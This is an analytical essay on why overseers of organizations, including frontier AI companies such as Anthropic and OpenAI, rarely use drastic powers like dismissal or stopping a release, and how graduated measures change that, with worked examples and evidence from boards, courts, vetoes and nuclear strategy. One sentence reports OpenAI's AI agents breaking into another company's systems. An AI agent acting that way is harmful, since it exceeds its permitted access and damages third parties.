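# Why overseers rarely use all-or-nothing powers, and what graduated powers change

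## The powers overseers hold and the argument about them

An overseer is a person or body with formal authority to check an organization it does not run, such as a hospital's board, a charity's trustees or the agency that licenses a nuclear plant. Overseers mostly read reports, ask questions and attend meetings. Their formal powers are often few and drastic. For example, a board can dismiss the chief executive, and a regulator can revoke a licence.

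Overseers seldom use all-or-nothing powers, such as dismissing a chief executive or closing a plant. One explanation is that using them does so much damage that an overseer will tolerate a great deal first. If that is right, these powers may restrain nobody most of the time, and the overseer might achieve more with smaller measures, such as a short delay or an order to fix a named fault. The argument could apply to any powerful organization, but it matters a good deal at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who "actually gets to say no" when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's stated mission.

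### Running, advising, vetoing and removing

"Saying no" can mean several different things. Before OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, releases a new model, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, as Stokel-Walker describes. This is advice, which the chief executive may accept or reject. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough, which is part of running the company.

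A veto is the power to stop a proposed action but not to change its terms. Someone with a veto over releases could keep a model off the market, but could not order the company to release it with tighter safeguards, or to a few hundred testers first. In practice, a veto holder can tell managers what would be acceptable, and managers who want their release will probably listen. A veto can therefore also be used to bargain, though only the managers can make the next proposal.

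The power to remove leaders acts on people instead of decisions. A board that can dismiss a chief executive does not thereby get a say over next Tuesday's release. It can change who decides about the one after that, or it can hope that the prospect of dismissal has already shaped the decision. Sometimes the distance is longer. At Anthropic a trust elects most of the directors, and the directors oversee the management. Trustees who objected to a release, and had only this power to work with, would need to replace directors, who would then need to overrule or replace the managers, by which time the model might have been out for weeks. (Who has the final word on releasing a dangerous model at Anthropic isn't clear from its prospectus, Stokel-Walker notes.)

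Real oversight bodies mix these roles. Anthropic's trust chooses directors and, according to Anthropic, also advises the board and the company's leadership on the benefits and risks of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board that oversees him. Most directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI also sit on the company's board. So it helps to ask, for each decision, whether the overseer can recommend, block, or only replace the people who decide.

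### Who can say no at a frontier AI company

Directors choose the chief executive and can dismiss one, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. But a majority of board seats does not always give a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post written in early October 2026, before Anthropic's share sale, describes a board with seven seats. Shareholders had elected three directors, and the trust could fill the other four seats but had left one empty. The chief executive could break ties, so the trust's directors would have lost if the two groups had split three to three.

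A board can also hand safety questions to a committee. OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that can hold up a release. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, the head of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official (Dastin and Kerber, 2026, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

A mission trust is a body that holds special votes in a company to protect the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale. The seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, but this report does not count them as overseers because they lead the company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation plays a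 similar role to the trust at OpenAI and can appoint and remove every director of the company.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's trust also has a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, mentions no such veto. It describes a right to advance notice of certain key actions and a broad right to ask the company for information.

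Public authorities oversee AI companies from outside. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In the United States, the Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict who gets access to a model, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. State attorneys general have authority over OpenAI because a charity controls it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records the nonprofit's promises from the company's restructuring, including 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

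### All-or-nothing powers and graduated tools

An all-or-nothing power is one that its holder can use only in full or not at all. Suppose a football referee's only power were to abandon the match. A player who pulled an opponent's shirt would run no risk, because no referee would abandon a match over a minor foul. Real referees have graduated tools, a set of measures of increasing severity, most of them far less disruptive than abandoning the match. They can have a quiet word, award a free kick, show a yellow card and then a red one, or abandon the match if the crowd invades the pitch.

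The imaginary referee is helpless because using the power would cause so much loss. The loss can fall on the organization, the overseer, or the purpose the overseer serves. A regulator whose only sanction was a fixed fine of ten euros would also hold an all-or-nothing power, but could use it routinely because little would be lost each time. The argument concerns all-or-nothing powers whose use causes great losses.

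A power that seems all-or-nothing can sometimes be divided. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This was close to a full stop for anyone who wasn't American. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) records that by the end of the month the department had authorized release to specific trusted partners, and DW reports that it lifted the controls entirely about three weeks after the order. The department had divided its stop by recipient and by time. Dismissing a chief executive is much harder to divide, because the dismissal can't apply only to foreign customers, and a chief executive who is brought back after three weeks returns to a changed company.

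### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this.

1. **The overseer's main powers are all-or-nothing.** This is false if the overseer already holds smaller measures that bite on the same decisions.
2. **Using them is enormously costly.** This is false if the overseer can use them without losing much, or if the loss falls on people whose losses don't weigh with it.
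3. **So the overseer uses them only in extreme cases.** This is false if overseers use them over middling matters in spite of the cost, or fail to use them even in extreme cases.
4. **The people under oversight know this and discount the threat.** This is false if managers still change what they do for fear of a power that nobody has used.
5. **Cheaper measures would be used, and so would restrain.** This is false if overseers leave cheap measures idle too, or if the organization absorbs them and carries on as before.

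Overseers also defer because they depend on the people they oversee, lack expertise, or fear personal liability. These reasons fall outside the argument because they would apply even if using the power had few drawbacks.

Some of the premises can be true while others are false. The first three explain why a power goes unused, which is not in itself a reason for complaint, since a fire extinguisher also goes unused. The fourth supplies that reason. If it is false, the overseer may be doing its job without acting, though smaller measures could still be worth having. If the first four are true but the fifth is false, the problem is real but the proposed remedy doesn't work.

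The first premise fits some AI overseers much better than others. It describes OpenAI's old board fairly well. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* says that board's "primary leverage" was its ability to replace the chief executive, who ran the company day to day. Anthropic's trust looks similar, at least on the published terms. It can elect and remove directors, but it has little between that power and the weaker ones of advice, notice and questions. The premise fits OpenAI's safety committee badly. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns, and the agreement with California lets it require "mitigation measures", the most severe of which is halting a release. On paper, the committee already has the graduated tools that the argument recommends. The remaining questions are how often it uses them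 and what they achieve.

 

The usual example for the second premise is the dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. TIME reports that the company's main investor, venture capitalists and the staff all pressed for a reversal, that Altman returned five days later, and that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The dismissal hurt both the company and the overseers. Using such a power can also harm the mission. Governance Intelligence summarizes a paper that describes "Ben & Jerry's risk", the risk that directors whom investors cannot easily remove will overreach and damage the purpose they were there to protect. The name refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board had the task of guarding its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. Overseers may also lose the power itself. In the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders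 could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions.

A regulator has come close to stating the third premise. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, took the remark as a new kind of public warning. The Commerce Department's June order is a partial counterexample. The department ordered something close to a full stop and dropped it within a month, perhaps because most of the immediate burden fell on Anthropic and its customers.

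The fourth premise is the hardest to check because it is about what managers believe. When an overseer never acts, an outside observer can't tell whether managers ignore it or take such care not to provoke it that it has no reason to act.

There is some evidence on the fifth, and it is better on use than on restraint. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Such requests are about the mildest measure it has. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions.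 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites this testimony as encouraging but notes that the committee's members are part-time and that there is no public sign that it has its own staff.

So at least one overseer with a less drastic measure has used it more than once. Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back. That could mean that OpenAI takes the committee seriously, or that the delays were too minor to be worth disputing. Outsiders don't know which models were delayed, for how long, or whether the company changed them in the meantime. Changes to the models would show that the committee had restrained the company.

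## Why an overseer holds back from a very costly power

When an overseer stops a release or dismisses a chief executive, several groups lose something, and the overseer may care about some of them more than others. The organization loses sales and time. The management magazine strategy+business describes how an unplanned change of chief executive slows growth projects, delays deals and leads valued employees to look for other jobs. That description introduces a study by the consulting firm Strategy&, which has some interest in presenting bad successions as expensive. Staff and customers also lose, though most of them had no part in whatever the overseer objected to. If a regulator withdraws an AI model, a hospital that built its appointment system on that model has to find another.

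Overseers can also lose their own positions. The board of the computer maker HP forced out its chief executive, Mark Hurd, over ethics violations, and his successor then asked for directors to volunteer to resign (Bloxham, 2011, *Should more CEOs be fired?*). Directors who fire a chief executive may worry that other companies won't want them on their boards.

The harm to the mission is harder to see. Suppose a company is more careful than its rivals and its board stops a model. If customers switch to a less careful rival's model, some of the harm the board wanted to prevent happens anyway. An industry regulator can avoid part of this problem by holding every company to the same rule, but a board controls only its own company and has to guess what rivals would do. Its managers want the release, so they will probably give it the most pessimistic guess.

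### A worked example

Let L be the expected harm from a release, which is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage if it does. A 10% chance of damage worth 600 (in millions of dollars, say) gives L = 60. Stopping the release prevents all of the harm but costs 100, counting everybody's losses.

An overseer that has only the stop and wants to minimize the total loss should use it only when L is above 100. At L = 60 it should do nothing, because stopping would destroy 100 to save 60, and the same is true at L = 99. So quite a large harm can go unanswered even if the overseer is brave, independent and well informed.

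Now suppose that the overseer gets two cheaper measures. A delay costs 5 and prevents 40% of the harm, perhaps because testers find some of the faults in the extra time. A required fix, which is an order to correct a named fault by a set date, costs 15 and prevents 80%. The total loss is the cost of the measure plus the harm that still gets through:

| Expected harm L | Do nothing | Delay (5 + 0.6L) | Required fix (15 + 0.2L) | Stop |
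|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 17 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 41 | 27 | 100 |
| 300 | 300 | 185 | 75 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 305 | 115 | 100 |

The delay is worth its cost of 5 when 40% of L is more than 5, or above L = 12.5. The fix costs 10 more than the delay and prevents another 40% of the harm, so it becomes the better choice above L = 25. The stop costs 85 more than the fix and prevents the last 20%, so it's the best choice only above L = 425.

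With graduated powers, the overseer acts usefully when L is between 12.5 and 100, where it used to do nothing. This closes most of the gap at the low end. At L = 60, the total loss falls from 60 to 27. People usually have this benefit in mind when they recommend graduated tools.

But the overseer also stops releases much less often. When L is between 100 and 425, it now orders a fix where it would once have stopped the release. Adding the delay alone would have raised the threshold for a stop from 100 to about 158. If the numbers are right, this is also an improvement, since at L = 300 the fix reduces the total loss from 100 to 75. Still, anyone who wants smaller measures because the overseer hardly ever stops anything should expect even fewer stops once it has them.

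A lot then depends on whether the fix works. At L = 300, it beats the stop only if it prevents more than about 72% of the harm, because it costs 85 less than the stop and so can let through at most 85 of the 300. If it prevents only half, the total loss is 165, and the stop would have been better. The company usually knows more about the fault than the overseer does and has a strong incentive to be optimistic about the repair. In some real cases, small measures have replaced a stop that was needed. The same mistake matters less when L is small. At L = 60, a fix that prevents half the harm leaves a total loss of 45, which is worse than the delay's 41 but still better than doing nothing.

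The threshold for using a stop also depends on competitors. If a competitor would cause half of the same harm anyway, a stop prevents only half of L, so an overseer with no other measure available should order a stop only when L is above 200.

### What a dismissal costs, and what directors act as if it costs

The overseer in the example counts everyone's losses equally, but a director who expects to lose a board seat or a friend may not. In *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) tried to measure the gap between what firing a chief executive costs shareholders and what directors act as if it costs. Directors might not know or admit the second figure, so Taylor inferred it from how rarely they fire chief executives.

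In Taylor's model, a board starts with a rough estimate of its chief executive's ability. It revises that estimate as it sees the company's profits relative to the industry's and other signs, such as changes in market share. At each point it can keep the chief executive or hire a new one of uncertain ability. Firing has a cost to the company, which includes severance pay, search fees and disruption, and may have a further cost that only the directors bear. The higher the total cost, the worse a chief executive has to look before the board fires them, so dismissals are rarer. Taylor could therefore look for the cost that made dismissals as rare in the model as in real life.

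To count actual firings, Taylor took chief executives' departures between 1970 and 2006 from *Forbes* executive pay lists and used *Wall Street Journal* stories to judge which were forced. About 2% of chief executives at the 500 largest companies were fired each year, and 17% of all tenures ended in a firing.

Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that boards behaved as if firing a chief executive cost the company about $1.3 billion, when the actual cost was about $300 million. He calls the remaining $1 billion entrenchment. It could come from the stress of the change, from the loss of a business ally or golfing friend, or from directors who care more about working with someone they like than about the share price. In the model, boards without entrenchment would fire 13% of chief executives a year, and shareholder value would rise by 3%. The total is less certain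 than these round numbers suggest. The paper's abstract says only that boards act as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders "at least $200million", though it also attributes most of the cost to entrenchment.

An overseer that holds back from a drastic power may be doing its job if using the power would do serious real harm, but it is protecting itself at other people's expense if the harm would be mostly to the overseer personally. Taylor's average board seems to have held back for both reasons, but more to protect itself.

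In the worked example, an overseer with the same bias as Taylor's average board would treat the stop's cost of 100 as if it were about 433. If the stop were its only power, it would do nothing until L reached 433. If it could also order a fix at no personal cost, it would prefer the fix to the stop until L was about 2,090. At L = 1,000, the overseer with only the stop would stop the release at a true cost of 100, while the one with both powers would order the fix, for a total loss of 215. Smaller measures therefore help a self-protective overseer deal with small and middling harms, but they also give it an easier way to avoid stopping a very large one.

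It isn't clear that directors of large companies have this bias. Taylor found that the entrenchment cost was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, perhaps because those directors are better known and care more about their reputations. It was also lower after 1990 than before. The leading AI companies are large and closely watched, so their directors might behave like those in Taylor's larger half. On the other hand, OpenAI directors lost their seats after dismissing Sam Altman, so the personal risk was real for them.

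Dismissals may also be less rare than they appear. Jenter and Lewellen (2017), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, compared how often chief executives leave when the company does badly with how often they leave when it does very well, and attributed the difference to performance, without relying on the usual split between forced and voluntary departures. By this method, poor performance accounts for between 38% and 55% of all departures, about twice the share that earlier researchers had classified as forced. Even supposedly voluntary departures were twice as common among the worst performers as among the best, at 13.7% a year against 6.8%. Some of those chief executives may have left after a tactful conversation with the chair. If so, boards already have an option between advice and dismissal, although the method can't show who started the conversation.

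Open dismissals have become more common as well. The rate was nearly 4% a year between 2000 and 2006, according to Bloxham. The research firm exechange, which scores departures by its own method, counted 134 forced exits in 2024 among the 3,000 largest listed American companies, or about 4.5% (*CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, 2025). It had counted 48 in 2017. So it's too strong to say that boards use this power only in extreme cases. Yet four in ten chief executives keep their jobs through five years of the worst results in their class, measured by return on assets, according to Stanford GSB's *Many Companies Aren’t Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs*. David Larcker, a professor there, attributes this to boards' aversion to risk.

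Some of the patience may be sensible. Taylor points out that a talented person might not take the job without some protection from dismissal, in which case a friendly board could help shareholders when they hire and hurt them later. In the model in *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2026), a board that waits learns more about the person it might promote, so it can be right to delay an appointment even if outsiders see the delay as indecision.

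Geelen and Hajda's model also suggests that, besides adding smaller measures, an overseer could lower the cost of the drastic one. A board that has watched a possible successor at work for some years doesn't have to pay for an outside search and has a better idea of whom it's getting. In the worked example, preparation that cut the cost of a stop from 100 to 40 would let an overseer with no other measure act from L = 40. With the fix also available, the stop would become the best choice above L = 125 instead of 425. Yet Geelen and Hajda cite a finding that 49% of boards could not name a permanent successor if they had to, and in their model boards give successors the least attention when the chief executive is doing well. At an AI company, dismissal could therefore be most costly just when the chief executive is most admired.

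### Doubt and the size of the penalty

An overseer rarely knows for certain that something is wrong. It has a suspicion and some evidence, and a drastic measure would do a lot of damage if the suspicion were mistaken.

Economists have studied this problem in courts. Some older models of law enforcement implied that the state could save money by inspecting rarely and giving every offender it caught the maximum penalty. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, objected that judges and juries would convict less often if penalties were harsher. A harsher penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse, so judges and juries require stronger evidence, and more guilty people go free. Imposing very large penalties for every offence might therefore encourage crime.

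A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict when guilt is more likely than not. Suppose a harsher sentence for the same crime makes the wrongful conviction nine times as bad as the wrongful acquittal. The juror should then convict only when at least 90% sure, even if the evidence is the same.

The same is true in the worked example, where an AI model either has a dangerous fault that would do damage worth 500 or is harmless. An overseer that can only order a stop should do so when it thinks a fault is more than 20% likely, since the expected damage then exceeds 100, the loss from a stop. With all three measures, it should order a delay at 2.5%, a fix at 5% and a stop only at 85%. Milder measures let an overseer act on weak evidence, which is often all it has before a release. The criminologist John Braithwaite has made a related point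 about regulators who have only a drastic sanction.

There is good historical evidence for Andreoni's idea. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1772 and 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times, which let the researchers compare offences that had just stopped being capital with those that hadn't. Abolition raised the chance of a conviction by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), a summary of the research. When the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, the chance of a conviction rose by about 5 points. This estimate is weaker because it only compares trials before and after the change. Neither effect faded with time.

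By contrast, a laboratory experiment found that doubling the size of a punishment made no difference to how often people used it. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) put 504 people at the University of Bonn into groups of three. One person could take points from another. The third saw a coloured ball that gave an unreliable hint about whether this had happened, and could then deduct points from the suspect, worth €4 in some groups and €8 in others. Better evidence did change how often people punished.

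A juror deciding whether to send someone to the gallows has more reason to hesitate than a student deducting €8, so both results may be right. An overseer considering whether to close a company or dismiss its leader is closer to the juror's position. It is less clear whether the effect also appears with middling sanctions, such as a moderate fine. Baumann and Friehe also found that people who were tempted to take points paid attention to how likely they were to be punished but were little influenced by the size of the penalty. At least in small matters, then, a mild measure that an overseer uses often may deter better than a severe one it seldom uses.

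### If the overseer cannot estimate L

The worked example assumes that the overseer can estimate L. A bridge overseer can look up how often similar bridges have failed, but the overseer of a new AI model has no such record for the harms that worry people most, and its estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten.

Boards struggle with an easier task. Corporate directors have years of accounts from which to judge a chief executive, and they still confuse bad management with bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, examined 1,590 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2001. When the industry's contribution to a company's results fell from fairly good to fairly poor, the probability of a dismissal rose by about half, though no chief executive controls an industry. Jenter and Lewellen found that boards go on revising their opinions just as sharply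 after ten years, as if they never quite work out how able the person is. (The ability, or how well it suits the company, may itself keep changing.)

Smaller measures offer some protection against bad estimates. If the overseer believes L is 60 when it is really 600, and it has only the stop, it does nothing and the loss is 600. With all three measures, it orders the fix and the loss is 135. The smaller measures hurt if it believes L is 300 when it is really 600, because it orders the fix instead of using the stop, but the extra loss is only 35.

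This comparison slightly overstates the value of the fix, because it assumes the fix still prevents 80% of the harm when the harm is ten times larger than anyone thought. An overseer that has missed most of the danger has probably also ordered the company to repair the wrong thing. If the fix prevents only 20% of the real harm, the loss in the first case is 495, which is hardly better than doing nothing.

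Learning more before choosing may greatly reduce an overseer's losses. Suppose L is equally likely to be 20 or 800, for an average of 410. An overseer that must choose at once should order the fix, with an average loss of 97. If it could learn the value of L first, it would order a delay at 20 and a stop at 800, with an average loss of 58.5. The knowledge therefore saves 38.5 on average, many times the loss that a delay itself causes. A delay provides this knowledge only if someone runs tests during it.

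The example also assumes that the overseer compares average losses, so it treats a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 as equal. Many people would accept a certain loss larger than 10 to avoid the second, particularly if nobody could recover from it. An overseer with this preference would stop some releases well below L = 425.

### Take-it-or-leave-it bargaining

So far, the release's L has been fixed. In practice, managers decide how risky a release will be, and they can work out how much risk the overseer will tolerate. If the overseer's only power is to stop the release, managers who know the numbers can propose one with L = 99 and expect the overseer to allow it. The premise that managers discount a drastic threat holds up to that point. Above it, they have a reason to be careful, because the overseer would stop a release with L = 300.

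Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this kind of bargaining in local government. An official proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. The official wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps out of a sincere belief in the service, as a school superintendent might. If the voters reject the budget, they get a fallback set by law in advance, such as last year's budget or no money at all. They will accept any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, so the official proposes the largest such budget. The official can therefore ask for more when the fallback is worse for the voters.

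The same reasoning applies to an overseer with a veto. Suppose a company's release plans are scored by how much risk they take. The managers' ideal is 100, and the overseer's is 20 rather than zero because it wants the company to release something. If a rejection leads to a crisis in which the chief executive resigns, and the overseer finds this as bad as a plan 80 points away from its ideal, it will accept anything up to 100, so the managers propose 100 and get it. If a rejection leads only to a three-week delay, which the overseer finds as bad as a plan 15 points away, it will accept nothing above 35. The managers then have to propose 35, which is 65 points lower than when a rejection meant a crisis.

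Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a town that must demolish its old bridge to build a new one. Voters will approve an extravagant replacement if the old bridge is in bad condition, but will insist on something more modest if it's in decent condition. Romer and Rosenthal also show that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer means closing the service. Similarly, if managers at an AI company could always release a model to a few hundred testers without permission, the overseer could reject a full release without shutting down the whole project, and so could be more demanding.

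Until 1987, many Oregon school districts had little or no money to fall back on if voters rejected the proposed budget. The state then introduced a safety net that let districts spend at least as much as the year before, even if voters said no. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. School budgets differ greatly from AI releases, but these actual votes are evidence that a milder fallback strengthens people who can only say yes or no.

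The model is narrow. It assumes one vote and an official who knows exactly what the voters will accept, and Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Repeated proposals can change the result a great deal. In the model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the proposer can make several proposals in a row, each starting from whatever the last vote left in place. Under fairly general conditions, the proposer gets their favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was. This works because a different majority can approve each step, so some members end up worse off than before. Managers could perhaps do this to a divided board, but not to a single regulator who only ever accepts improvements.

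A delay also differs from Romer and Rosenthal's fallback because it ends. Managers who don't much mind waiting can propose 100, wait three weeks and propose 100 again. The overseer gets its concession only if waiting hurts the managers or if it is willing to delay them repeatedly. If a company is racing a competitor to release a model, a three-week delay may hurt enough to make its managers concede.

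If managers know what the overseer will accept, they never propose anything it would reject. They propose 100 to the overseer that dreads its fallback and 35 to the one that doesn't. Both approve, so neither ever uses its veto, although the first gets nothing and the second gets most of what it wanted.

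## Whether a power that is never used can still restrain

An outsider who judged those two overseers by how often they used their veto would think them equally weak. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that managers discount a drastic power, because a veto may go unused when managers change their plans in advance to avoid it.

### The rule of anticipated reactions

Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, used the term "rule of anticipated reactions" for the way officials adjust their decisions to the response they expect. His example was the British Foreign Office, where he said officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to one move or another. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, once said in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought officials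 rarely had to reverse course because they had guessed these reactions correctly, not because the public had little influence.

The influence wasn't always good. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to say that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia, because he thought the Liberal public's reaction would bring down the government. Friedrich calls this influence "of the most fatal sort". Similarly, managers in a company might dread the board's reaction so much that they hide a fault from it.

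Friedrich's rule is also too narrow to support the objection. It covers only cases where somebody has forced at least one reversal, and even then Friedrich calls influence only likely. The Venezuela dispute mattered because officials learned from it that the public could make them back down. An overseer that has never made anyone back down may still restrain managers, but that doesn't follow from the rule.

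### Vetoes and threats in Washington

American presidents can veto bills that Congress has passed. The political scientist Charles Cameron studied the 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992 in his book *Veto Bargaining* (2000). His later survey of the research, *The Presidential Veto*, puts the veto rate for those years at about 2% of all enactments. Most of those enactments were minor, but for very important legislation under divided government, when the president's opponents control Congress, the rate was as high as 20%.

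Presidents threatened vetoes more often than they used them, and the threats usually won at least some concession. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, examined 443 bills, 106 of which presidents had threatened to veto. For each threatened bill, they noted what the president had objected to and checked whether Congress then changed it. Congress gave way completely on 10 bills, partly on 63 and not at all on 33, and presidents vetoed all 33.

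These figures understate the effect, because the sample included every veto of a significant bill but only a fraction of the bills presidents signed. The published weights imply that Congress changed about nine in ten of the threatened bills it passed.

A threat may also stop a bill from passing. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* covers 844 threatened bills up to 2016. More than three-quarters of them never reached the president, but 58% of unthreatened bills that had passed one chamber also failed. Presidents presumably threaten the more contentious bills, which would fail more often anyway, so the threats probably explain only part of the difference.

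Congress sometimes passes a new version of a bill after a veto. Cameron found that the new version had often moved towards the president's position. According to Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, 80% of re-passed bills contained some concession, though the notes come with a warning that they may contain mistakes.

Cameron argues that vetoes actually happen because Congress has to guess what the president will accept. This uncertainty can benefit the president. Suppose the managers in the earlier example don't know whether the overseer will accept plans up to 35 or up to 80, and a rejection is worth 0 to them. Either overseer would accept 35, while proposing 80 gets the managers 80 from a lenient overseer and nothing from a strict one. Proposing 80 is therefore worth the risk only if they think the chance of a strict overseer is below about 56%. If they put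 the chance at 60%, they propose 35, and even a lenient overseer gets the safer plan.

An overseer can create this kind of doubt on purpose. A president may veto a bill he would have been willing to sign, hoping Congress will think him stricter than he is and concede more next time. This is risky because the bargaining may break down, and a minor bill usually fails after a first veto. But it gives a drastic power a possible benefit that the worked example left out. In that example, stopping a release with L = 60 caused a loss of 100 and prevented harm of only 60. If the stop also made managers more careful, so that each of the next ten releases did at least 4 less harm, the harm prevented would total at least 100, enough to offset the loss.

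Wrong guesses by Congress about what the president will veto can't explain every veto. Congress sometimes sends the president a popular bill before an election so that voters will see him veto it. Cameron and McCarty (2004) cite a study by Gilmour in which newspapers had predicted most vetoes, so those vetoes can't have surprised Congress much.

Presidents also often back down, signing an estimated 53% of the bills they had threatened to veto even though they got only part of what they had asked for. So a threat can be useful without being a firm commitment. It may work mainly by showing Congress which parts of a bill the president most dislikes. An overseer that objected equally strongly to every release would lose this benefit, because managers couldn't tell which objections were serious.

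It is hard to tell from this whether an unused power restrains. Every president has had the veto, as Cameron points out, so nobody can compare bills written under the veto with bills written without it. Presidents also constantly threaten to veto important bills under divided government, and 37 of 45 presidents had used the veto by the time of the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations*.

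A president who vetoes a bill may lose some popularity but keeps his job. OpenAI's safety committee is in a somewhat similar position, since it can hold up a release and go on to review the next one. Directors who dismiss a chief executive may lose their own seats, as most of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman did. The evidence from Washington is therefore fairly good support for the idea that a veto restrains when its holder talks about it often and uses it occasionally, but much weaker support for the idea that a power of dismissal restrains when nobody mentions it.

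### Massive retaliation and small steps

Nuclear strategists argued about a sanction far more destructive than any board's. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would depend mainly on its capacity to retaliate massively "by means and at places of our choosing". Until then the country had tried to be ready to meet an attack anywhere with local forces. According to Dulles (1954), in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, this had raised the cost of security to more than $50 billion a year. He still wanted some local defence, and compared the new policy to a town where people lock their doors but don't keep an armed guard in every home, because the fear of punishment deters most burglars.

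Dulles's argument about cost is a good one for all-or-nothing powers in general. Graduated tools need staff to run them, such as inspectors and testers. A board needs no extra staff to hold the power of dismissal, so that power costs very little if it deters misconduct without ever being used.

People may not believe a threat that would be ruinous to carry out. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, says that such threats have "a certain built-in implausibility". A threat of nuclear retaliation might have been believable against a full invasion of Western Europe, but not against the seizure of one village. An enemy could therefore have seized several villages one after another without ever doing anything that seemed worth a nuclear war.

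The same thing can happen in the worked example. An overseer with only the stop would prevent a single release with L = 101, but would allow ten releases with L = 60 each, for a total expected harm of 600. If it noticed the pattern, it might stop the second or third release to discourage the rest. But it would have to accept an immediate loss for an uncertain benefit, and managers might doubt that it would do so.

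The threat of massive retaliation became even less believable as the Soviet Union acquired nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back. Kugler's *The Great Strategy Debate* describes how this led NATO, the Western military alliance, to look for a new strategy. In December 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response". NATO planners listed its options as direct defence, deliberate escalation and a general nuclear response. These options were graduated, though the last was as drastic as massive retaliation.

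### A threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way to make a catastrophic sanction useful against smaller offences. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. If the first starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat may tip over even if nobody wants it to.

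Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The person making the threat has to be willing to risk disaster, but never has to choose it. A small war in Europe could deter the Soviet Union partly because it might get out of control. He imagined a series of trip wires, each of which might set off a general war. As the enemy crossed more of them, the sanction became more likely but stayed the same size.

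In the worked example, the overseer loses 100 from a stop, so a 5% risk of one is an expected loss of 5. An overseer that would never order a stop at L = 60 could reasonably run that risk if it expected managers to respond. But the managers' expected loss shrinks too. If they would lose 80 from a stop, a 5% risk is an expected loss of only 4, which won't deter them from anything they value more than that. Schelling accepts that scaling down the risk may weaken the threat.

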